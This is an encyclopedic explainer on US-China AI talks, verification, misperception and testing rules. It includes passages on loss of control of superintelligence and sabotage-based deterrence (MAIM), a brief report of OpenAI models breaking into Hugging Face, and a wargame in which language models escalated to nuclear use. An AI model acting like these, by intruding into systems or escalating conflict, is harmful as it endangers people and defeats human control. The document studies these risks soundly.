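# Verification channels between the United States and China on advanced AI

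## What the two governments have agreed and what the basic terms mean

Verification channels between the United States and China are ways each government could learn about the other's advanced AI and check what it learns: official and unofficial talks, warning lines, inspections, technical monitoring of data centres, and shared tests of models. Most of these are still proposals. The official record since 2024 consists of a few meetings, an affirmation of human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a reported understanding on military AI, and a September 2026 agreement to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents.

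US officials want to know what the most capable Chinese models can do and how the Chinese armed forces use them. Chinese officials want to know the same about the United States, and neither side will simply take the other's word. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes an example of this distrust from September 2026. Several prominent people in the AI industry, including Dario Amodei, head of the US company Anthropic, had called for stricter regulation. President Donald Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race, while the Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" to help the United States win it.

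### Kinds of talks

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part.

- Track 1: official talks between governments. American and Chinese officials held Track 1 talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024.
- Track 1.5: talks that mix serving officials, attending in a private capacity or as observers, with outside experts. A workshop on model testing where a US Commerce Department official listens, but does not speak for the department, would be Track 1.5.
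- Track 2: talks among non-officials, often former officials and scholars with access to their governments. In one such series, reported in Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, experts from both countries worked through scenarios about AI systems that behave inconsistently.

Only officials in Track 1 can commit their governments to anything.

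### Verification, transparency and confidence-building

Verification means using evidence to check whether a party's statement is true or whether the party is following a rule. It often starts from a declaration, a party's formal account of its own sites, chips, models or activities. For example, an inspector might count the chips in a data centre and compare the total with the declared number.

Transparency requires less than verification. A government that publishes its laboratories' test results is being transparent, but a foreign reader who cannot repeat the tests has to trust the results.

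A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a notification or a visit, that lowers suspicion without limiting forces or capabilities. The incident channel of September 2026 is one, because either government could use it to warn the other without giving up a model or a weapon.

### Models, weights, compute and evaluations

Four technical terms come up in almost every proposal.

- Frontier model: an AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. In May 2026 Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, counted Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as frontier models; the label moves on as stronger models appear.
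- Model weights: the learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever holds them can run and alter it. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face's staff fought the attack with an open-source Chinese model, because the safeguards on closed American models had blocked them, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.
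- Compute: the processing used to train or run AI, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips and time. A Chinese company that rents chips in an overseas data centre obtains compute without importing a single chip.
- Evaluation: a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

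In November 2023, the US and Chinese governments recognised that they needed formal discussions of AI. Their representatives met in Geneva six months later. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, calls the results modest.

The meeting took place on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the participants. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, which manages relations with the United States, led the Chinese side. The science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator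 took part in supporting roles.

The two delegations reflected different ideas of what the meeting was for. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts for a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks of AI, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips. The American experts would have had few counterparts on the Chinese lead team with whom to compare notes on dangerous capabilities.

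The presence of the Chinese technical ministries complicates this picture slightly, because it put technical experts in the meeting or at least close to it, but those experts did not set the agenda. Geopolitechs compares the Chinese approach to earlier climate talks with Washington, which were both a technical discussion and a way to stabilize the whole relationship. American officials treated the meeting more narrowly, as a way to manage risks, misuse and security concerns.

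Both governments published accounts of the meeting afterwards. US officials called the discussions "candid and constructive", and Chinese officials called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The accounts also showed disagreements. US officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials objected to US restrictions on China's AI sector. The Chinese side also wanted the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance, which the US side did not endorse. The meeting produced no joint statement or cooperation project.

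No second round took place in 2024 or 2025, though one seemed likely for a while. In late August 2024, Wang Yi, China's most senior foreign-policy official, met the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Beijing. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on AI* noted at the time that the Chinese press release pointed to another official dialogue on AI.

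President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping did agree on one sentence when they met in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that both sides had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with this agreement, whereas Singer writes that Geneva failed to deliver meaningful progress. The Geneva talks took place six months before the Lima meeting, which fits the newsletter's account but does not prove it, since the leaders had other channels during that time.

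### Beijing, May 2026

Official discussion of AI risk then stopped for about two years. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his administration showed little interest in a safety dialogue. The two governments' negotiations on AI centred on export controls for chips.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had made no formal announcement by then, and what Americans knew came from television interviews. Trump told Fox News that the two leaders had talked about guardrails, that it was hard to agree on them while competing, and that "we want to have some guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling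 CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorist groups.

The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety, which could cover much more than keeping models away from terrorists. The wider summit documents were similarly vague. Liu compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which the White House promoted practical deals and the Chinese government a doctrine, both under the heading of stability.

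Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. Preparatory contacts came first. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, met China's science minister Yin Hejun on the sidelines of a G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and Bessent had "limited" exchanges with Chinese counterparts at a G20 finance meeting, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

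### New York and Washington, September 2026

On Sunday 20 September 2026, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade, with one sentence on AI at the end. Bessent said the US had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. China's commerce ministry later called the New York meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, which does not count the earlier talks in Geneva.

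The National Security Council, the State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry ran the 2024 talks in Geneva, while the officials in charge of tariffs ran the talks in New York. Officials at that level have more authority to strike a deal than the Geneva delegations had. They also have to deal with tariffs and other trade disputes at the same meeting.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the second day, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", adding that this was China's position too. Hours later, Xi said, standing beside Trump, that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". According to China's official account of the talks, as described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi proposed that the two sides continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse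 of AI.

The White House published its version of the short agreement late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published its own on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both.

| Point | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the forum | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
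| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The two versions match in substance. They cover the same technology, since "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. But they differ on the name itself. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", yet the State Council kept "AI" throughout the passage. The difference is small, but it shows that two governments can leave the same meeting with different accounts of what they agreed. The dates also differ, so an exchange in October would have satisfied the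 American wording but not the Chinese.

Neither version defines an incident or provides for any check on what the other side reports. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also noted that the kinds of event that would justify using the channel are undefined. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Wu reported no major breakthroughs at the summit but cited experts who thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

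Other analysts expected little more for the time being. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete. She said this makes "aggressive action together" very difficult.

### Shenzhen, November 2026, and the plan for Miami

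Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent had said in New York on 10 November that the meeting would "advance" the new dialogue and that the US expected to exchange best practices on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

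The main AI agreement that Bessent reported concerned military use. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

It is unclear whether the dialogue's promised November session took place. As of 17 November, the day before the APEC summit opened, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. In his reported remarks after Shenzhen, Bessent described what the two presidents agreed and did not mention a meeting of the dialogue. Both governments may count the Shenzhen talks as the "next exchange", which would fit Bessent's earlier remark that the summit would advance the dialogue. That would satisfy the September wording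 on the date, but the talks would be a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists on how to test models.

Trump and Xi next plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. The issues left for that meeting are mainly commercial: the final form of tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the future of the tariff truce. Bessent described the US approach to the meeting as "very realistic".

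### Where the two countries stand in models and chips

American companies lead in frontier models. In May 2026, Trump said the United States was ahead "by a lot", and Bessent called China "substantially behind" while describing its AI industry as very advanced. Singer predicted that same month that Chinese models would soon match the leading American ones at finding flaws in software. By September, American executives were worried about keeping the lead. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic that month and warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. None of these statements quantifies the gap, and the people who made them had policies or products to defend.

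The American advantage in chips appears to be larger. The most advanced AI chip that US export rules allow Chinese buyers to obtain is the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, and it requires a licence. Chinese companies have ordered few of them. Bessent's explanation in November was that they are trying to build their own chips and are "probably many years behind", though he was defending the export controls at the time. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

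### The dispute over "chips for safety"

China wants advanced AI chips that are subject to US export controls. People have therefore proposed that the US government ease those controls if the Chinese government commits to stronger safety measures for AI.

The case for the trade starts from what China has asked for. Chinese officials pressed for looser chip controls in Geneva in 2024, and these were among Xi's main requests in Washington in September 2026, according to Roytburg. A Fudan University analysis of the May summit put export controls first among the issues. If the US government wants a major concession from China, such as allowing foreign inspectors into its data centres, chips are the most obvious thing it could offer in return. A trade would also address the suspicion that safety is a pretext for withholding technology. Pakistan, a founding member of a Chinese-led AI cooperation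 organisation, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has argued that cooperation must be reciprocal and that China will not simply accept rules that the United States writes alone.

One argument against trading chips for safety promises is that chips add to a country's computing power from the day they arrive, and the exporter cannot easily get them back. A promise to test models more carefully can lapse without anyone abroad noticing, and the means of checking it do not yet exist. Singer wants the US government to reject any such deal, as it did in 2024, and argues that there is now less need for one because China has begun to invest more in AI safety for its own reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that Shanghai AI Lab's evaluations for extreme risks produced results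 similar to Anthropic's. Two governments that fear the same misuse can compare testing methods without either making concessions to the other.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* similarly recommends that talks on AI risk begin with narrow technical problems and restore a minimum of trust, and that any further dialogue on export controls proceed separately.

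Whether shared interest is enough depends largely on how much the safety measures require each side to give up. It is probably enough to get Chinese and American specialists to compare how they test for dangerous capabilities, since both sides gain and give away little. It is much less likely to get inspectors into a data centre. Supporters of a trade have a point there, because Singer's evidence is about a Chinese laboratory that developed and ran its own evaluations, which is little guide to what the Chinese government would let foreigners check. But the weak demand for the H200 counts against a trade. If Chinese companies do not want the chips they can already buy, an American offer would have to include better ones, which US officials are least willing to sell.

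Keeping the subjects apart is also harder in practice than on paper because the same officials handle AI and trade. For now the US government is not offering the exchange. The Commerce Department announced its new limits three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

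## How misreading can turn AI competition into conflict

Each government must guess much of what the other does with AI, and a wrong guess can lead it to take steps that make the other more hostile. Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Track 2 dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that both countries worry about "sleepwalking" into a conflict.

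### From an ambiguous act to a countermeasure

Suppose a Chinese company builds a large data centre in a remote province and does not explain what it is for.

1. Ambiguous act: the centre might run a shopping service or train a military model. A satellite photograph would look much the same in both cases.
2. Inference: American analysts have to judge which it is. They may lean towards the worse answer, because missing a military project would cost them more than a false alarm.
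3. Countermeasure: the US government tightens its chip rules, or moves an AI project of its own to a secret site.
4. The other side's reading: Chinese officials know that the centre is commercial, so they see no innocent reason for the American measure. They hide the next centre more carefully.

The hidden centre then gives American analysts another ambiguous act to explain.

Real exchanges have followed parts of this pattern. In March 2026, after reports that the Pentagon was talking to AI companies about AI-assisted reconnaissance of Chinese power facilities and networks, the Chinese Foreign Ministry raised "serious concerns" and promised all necessary measures in defence, according to MLex's *China raises 'serious concerns' over reported US AI plans targeting critical infrastructure* (2026). In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that China was highly likely to use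 AI frequently for hacking by 2028. British officials presented the warning as defensive, but Chinese officials treated it as hostile. Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026) reported that the ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, described it as an attempt to suppress China's AI development.

### Jervis's spiral and deterrence models

In 1976, the political scientist Robert Jervis set out two opposing answers to whether a government should respond to a suspicious act with reassurance or with threats. An MIT course note, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, summarises them.

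| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| How conflict starts | One state punishes another, expecting better behaviour, and frightens or angers it instead | One state makes concessions, expecting better behaviour, and the other concludes that threats work |
| What follows | More punishment and more hostility | More demands, until the other state ignores a final warning |
| Effect of reassurance | Usually helps | Usually harms |
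| Effect of threats | Usually harm | Usually help |

Whether to make concessions depends on the other state. Concessions are most dangerous when that state is knowingly hiding large aims, because it will take them as a sign of weakness. They are safer when it mainly wants to keep what it has, or sincerely thinks its demands are fair. According to the note, the choice also depends on the other state's strength, because a strong state is more likely than a weak one to think its threats won the concession, and on whether the concession would make that state more powerful.

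For the United States and China, the risk of making a concession depends on what is offered. Advanced chips increase the buyer's power, so selling them to a strong rival carries the danger described by the deterrence model. Telling a rival about an accident or letting it visit one data centre adds much less to its power, unless the visitors learn how to copy something. A government that is unsure which model fits can therefore offer information more safely than chips.

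States also misjudge how their own behaviour looks. In a later article, *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis argues that leaders generally think their own intentions are clear, especially when they do not want to expand, and so rarely consider how an adversary sees their actions. In 1907 and 1908, for example, President Theodore Roosevelt made a dispute with Japan look tense to get British help in restraining the Japanese, but British officials decided that Roosevelt needed restraining instead.

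### The inference in numbers

The same reasoning can be put as a small calculation. Let p be the probability that a rival is close to a decisive capability, meaning one that would let it dominate or disarm others. Let L be the loss from waiting if the rival really is close, and c the cost of acting, which a state pays whether or not its suspicion is right. If action always works, waiting costs p × L on average and acting costs c. Acting is cheaper when

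p > c/L

If c is 25 and L is 100, the state acts once p passes 25%.

Evidence changes p through Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if close) / P(evidence if not close)

Suppose American analysts start by putting p, the probability that China is close to a decisive capability, at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. They think there is an 80% chance that China would have a data centre like the unexplained one if it were close, and a 20% chance if it were not. Finding the centre therefore multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, and raises p to about 31%. The United States acts, although its analysts still think China is probably not close.

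China could respond in several ways.

- It could give a public assurance that no one can check. Suppose a China that was not close would always give one, and a China that was close would do so 90% of the time.
- It could allow an inspection that finds nothing alarming. Suppose the probability of this is 45% if China is not close, and 5% if it is close and has moved the project elsewhere.
- It could refuse an inspection. Suppose the probability of this is 90% if China is close and 50% if it is not, since a commercial company also has secrets to protect.

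| What American analysts know | p | Above the 25% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Before they find the centre | 10% | No |
| After they find it | 31% | Yes |
| After an assurance they cannot check | 29% | Yes |
| After an inspection that finds nothing alarming | 5% | No |
| After China refuses an inspection | 44% | Yes |

China's assurance is weak evidence because China would give it whether or not it had something to hide, while an inspection provides stronger evidence because a China with something to hide would usually fail or refuse it. The last row shows a drawback of proposing inspections, which is that a state that refuses for commercial reasons looks more dangerous than it did before anyone asked.

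All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on c, the cost of acting. If American leaders thought they could disable the centre with a cyberattack at a cost of 5 instead of 25, the threshold would fall to 5%. They would then have acted before anyone found the centre, and even a successful inspection would bring p only just below the threshold. The cost of acting includes the other side's response. Leaders overlook this response if they assume their rival understands that their purpose is defensive, so Jervis's point about self-image implies that states will often set c too low.

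### The American "missile gap"

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and in 1958 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind.

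The missile gap actually favoured the United States. American satellites began returning film in August 1960, and by September 1961 the official estimate of Soviet launchers had dropped to between 10 and 25. The true number was 10 or fewer.

The first half of the mechanism fits this case well. Khrushchev had reason to boast whether the Soviet arsenal was large or small, so his boasts should have changed American beliefs very little. Photographs of empty launch areas were much harder to fake. Khrushchev wanted to mislead, however, whereas the usual spiral model is about states that fail to make harmless intentions clear.

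Better information reassured the United States but did not stop the countermeasures. Kennedy's government sped up its missile programmes in 1961, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described American nuclear superiority. The Soviet leadership then knew that its bluff had failed, and the following year it sent missiles to Cuba. Historians usually count the nuclear imbalance among Khrushchev's motives, along with defending Cuba.

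### Soviet beliefs about American biological weapons after 1972

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the US Army then destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research.

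Many scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed that the United States had hidden its own programme rather than ended it. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he believed this too until December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found disused or converted buildings. He said officials in Moscow still wanted a report that the Americans had a programme.

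Nixon's announcement was like the uncheckable assurance in the calculation above. A suspicious Soviet official would have expected the same announcement whether or not the United States was honest. The 1991 visits gave stronger evidence, but they came almost 20 years late and apparently did little to persuade officials who wanted a particular answer.

It is less clear that misreading caused the Soviet programme. The belief that the Americans were cheating was also a convenient reason to keep large laboratories open, and Soviet leaders may have wanted an advantage in weapons that the United States had given up. In that case the deterrence model fits better, and a more convincing American disclosure would have shown Soviet leaders how far ahead they were.

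### Why AI is harder to read than missiles

Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not how capable its AI models are. The same data center can be used to train a new model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. A company can also greatly improve a model by changing its software, which requires no visible construction.

AI companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. A foreign government that tests only public products will underestimate its rival if the internal models are much stronger, and may overestimate its rival if it wrongly assumes they are. Published testing rules give some indication of what models a company has, but foreign officials can also interpret those rules as signals.

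Software also spreads quickly. Someone who steals a model's weights can have a working copy running almost at once, and a single paper can spread a new technique to other laboratories. This leaves less time to check a suspicion before acting on it, and makes it harder to tell an accident with a runaway system from an attack. But fast copying also shortens leads. If a rival's advantage will last only a few months, the loss from waiting may be smaller, which weakens the case for drastic action.

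Cyber operations add another difficulty because the same access to a foreign network can be used for spying or for later sabotage. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) describes an exchange from August 2026, after the US Justice Department and the FBI seized internet domains that they said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used against American infrastructure. The next day, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said the accusation lacked evidence and accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of placing capabilities inside China's National Time Service Center for possible use in destructive operations. Neither government accepted the other's account. Better AI tools for finding software flaws make such access easier to get, which gives both governments more reason to suspect each other.

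### The cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the operators of US national security systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It cited findings that leading AI companies had not made public and called them a major threat. On the same day the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency and a White House office said in a joint statement that the advances were not yet an immediate and widespread threat. Neither statement named the affected systems or the companies, according to *多家AI企业取得密码学新发现，美国国家安全局警告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) that relayed a Reuters report.

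Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and said it posed no immediate threat. This confirmation came from a close US ally, whose centre the NSA had briefed.

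The secrecy caused confusion even among Americans. People in the technology industry had pressed the government to explain the danger, according to 凤凰网's *美政府、科技巨头为何紧急呼吁升级加密* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. Two people who knew about the disclosures said the findings had not broken RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites and online banking. Another said details could help criminals. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had described attacks its model found on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened form of a common cipher. Those attacks threatened no system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), so publishing them was less risky.

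The Chinese government does not appear to have commented on the findings in the first days. State media covered the American warning as news, including in CGTN's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026) and Xinhua's *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (杨 (Yang), 2026). In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, had already named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, without alleging that anyone had used them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The month before, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) had reported private fears in China about a closed American model that China could not access.

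A Chinese analyst reading the December announcement could infer little about intent from the decision to withhold the methods, because a careful laboratory and a government that wanted to exploit the weaknesses would both do it. The public warning is more reassuring. It encourages everyone, including Chinese users, to replace the weak cryptography, and a government that wanted to keep reading foreign messages would have a reason to stay silent. But the analyst would still have some reason for suspicion. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and because the dates are missing, outsiders can't tell how long it knew about the weaknesses before it warned the public, or what it did in the meantime.

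If the laboratories broke a test key in front of Chinese experts, they would prove that they had an attack, but not that no one had used it. A list of affected algorithms would be more useful to Chinese defenders, but it would also show attackers where to look.

China also has some capability in this field. Researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in proposals for new Chinese encryption standards, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). Those proposals are experimental, so the result does not show that Chinese laboratories can match the unpublished American findings, but it does make it risky for US officials to assume that they will not find the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI made that point when they wrote that "American labs are not the only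 research labs".

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think that fear of a rival's AI could keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares the situation to nuclear deterrence, in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. The paper calls its version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

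1. A state that builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, either keeps control of it or loses control.
2. If it loses control, the survival of other states is at risk. If it keeps control, their survival is also at risk, because it could dominate them.
3. Superpowers will therefore not accept a large disadvantage in AI.
4. They are able to disable a rival's project. They could start with espionage and hidden sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and in the last resort bomb data centres.
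5. Each state knows this, so it expects a bid for sole control of superintelligence to fail and has less reason to try.

It seems plausible that a government convinced of the second premise would consider sabotage, as the argument predicts. The argument's advice depends on whether the threat of sabotage would deter. According to Jervis, deterrence depends on the punishment the other side perceives and how likely it thinks that punishment is. Hidden sabotage is weak on both counts, since the victim may mistake it for an ordinary fault and carry on.

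In the threshold calculation, the second premise makes L enormous, which lowers the level of belief at which a state should act. If acting would cause 1 unit of harm and waiting could cause 100, a 1% suspicion is enough to justify acting. A state that takes MAIM seriously will therefore attack on weak evidence unless it also believes that an attack would cause great harm, so misreading matters more in such a world than in ordinary competition.

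*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race because it would slow both sides. But the paper also argues that deterrence has serious limits, since it risks military escalation and probably could not stop AI progress for good. Its most specific objection is that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. But companies and governments need the same security to keep model weights away from thieves and terrorists.

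To reduce these dangers, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on which kinds of response are likely at each stage, build large data centres away from cities, and use inspections that protect confidential information. The first two could limit the damage from an attack or make it less likely to grow into a war. Only inspections deal with the false alarm itself, and they require the kind of cooperation that MAIM was supposed to work without.

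### A wargame with AI models as players

Direct evidence about how leaders would behave in an AI crisis is scarce. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models announced intentions, chose actions and predicted their opponent's actions. The game sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent saw only the result.

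At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Accidents of this kind occurred in 86%. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, as the spiral model would predict, and no AI model chose to accommodate its opponent fully.

The 95% figure is a poor guide to the risk of war between the United States and China, because language models in a game do not face voters, generals or their own deaths, and they may copy the drama of the strategy books and fiction in their training data. The accidents in the games are more useful, because they show how a player can respond sensibly to what it sees and still be reacting to a move no one intended. The accidents also matter for governments that might use such models for advice in a crisis.

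### Real conflicts of interest

Some of the rivalry does not come from misreading. The US government restricts chip exports partly to keep China from catching up in AI, so Chinese officials who say the controls are meant to hold China back have read them correctly, and more information about American motives would hardly change their position. In September the Chinese Foreign Ministry rejected Amodei's call for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In a 4 December briefing published by China's 外交部 (Foreign Ministry) (2026), spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that using export controls to build a technological "iron curtain" was unpopular.

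The political scientist James Fearon gave a more general form of this argument in 1995. States can go to war because they misjudge each other's strength or resolve, or because neither can bind itself to a promise. A country about to become much stronger may sincerely promise not to exploit its strength, and its rival may believe it but still expect a different government to break the promise later. Inspectors cannot remove that fear by counting chips, because they cannot check what a government will want in ten years.

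In the calculation above, disclosure changes p but not the underlying conflict. It prevents an attack only if what it reveals is reassuring. If inspectors found that China was close to a decisive capability, p would rise towards 100% and the American case for attacking would be stronger. A state that is ahead, or badly behind, therefore has a reason to refuse inspection even if it wants peace.

This view is right about chips and about both governments' wish to lead. It is a less convincing reason to give up on exchanging information, because a false alarm can hurt both states even when their interests are opposed. Edelman makes a similar point about the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, which have lasted seven years on "mutual interest" without mutual trust. In May, Bessent named the clearest shared interest, which is keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups.

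## How one country's testing rules look from the other capital

The American and Chinese governments both have procedures for examining AI models before release. The new American procedure is voluntary and secret and measures how well a model can hack, while the Chinese one is compulsory and mostly checks whether a chatbot gives politically acceptable answers. Officials in each country can treat the other country's rules as evidence of what its government fears, wants or already has.

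### CAISI's agreements with developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other American agency. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

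Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the U.S. government access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI has published some evaluations, but in June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause while the government implemented a new executive order. Two months earlier, the White House had pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days in the job because he had worked for Anthropic.

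Since April 2024 the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration has been testing, in a Top Secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

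1. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for the cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
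4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

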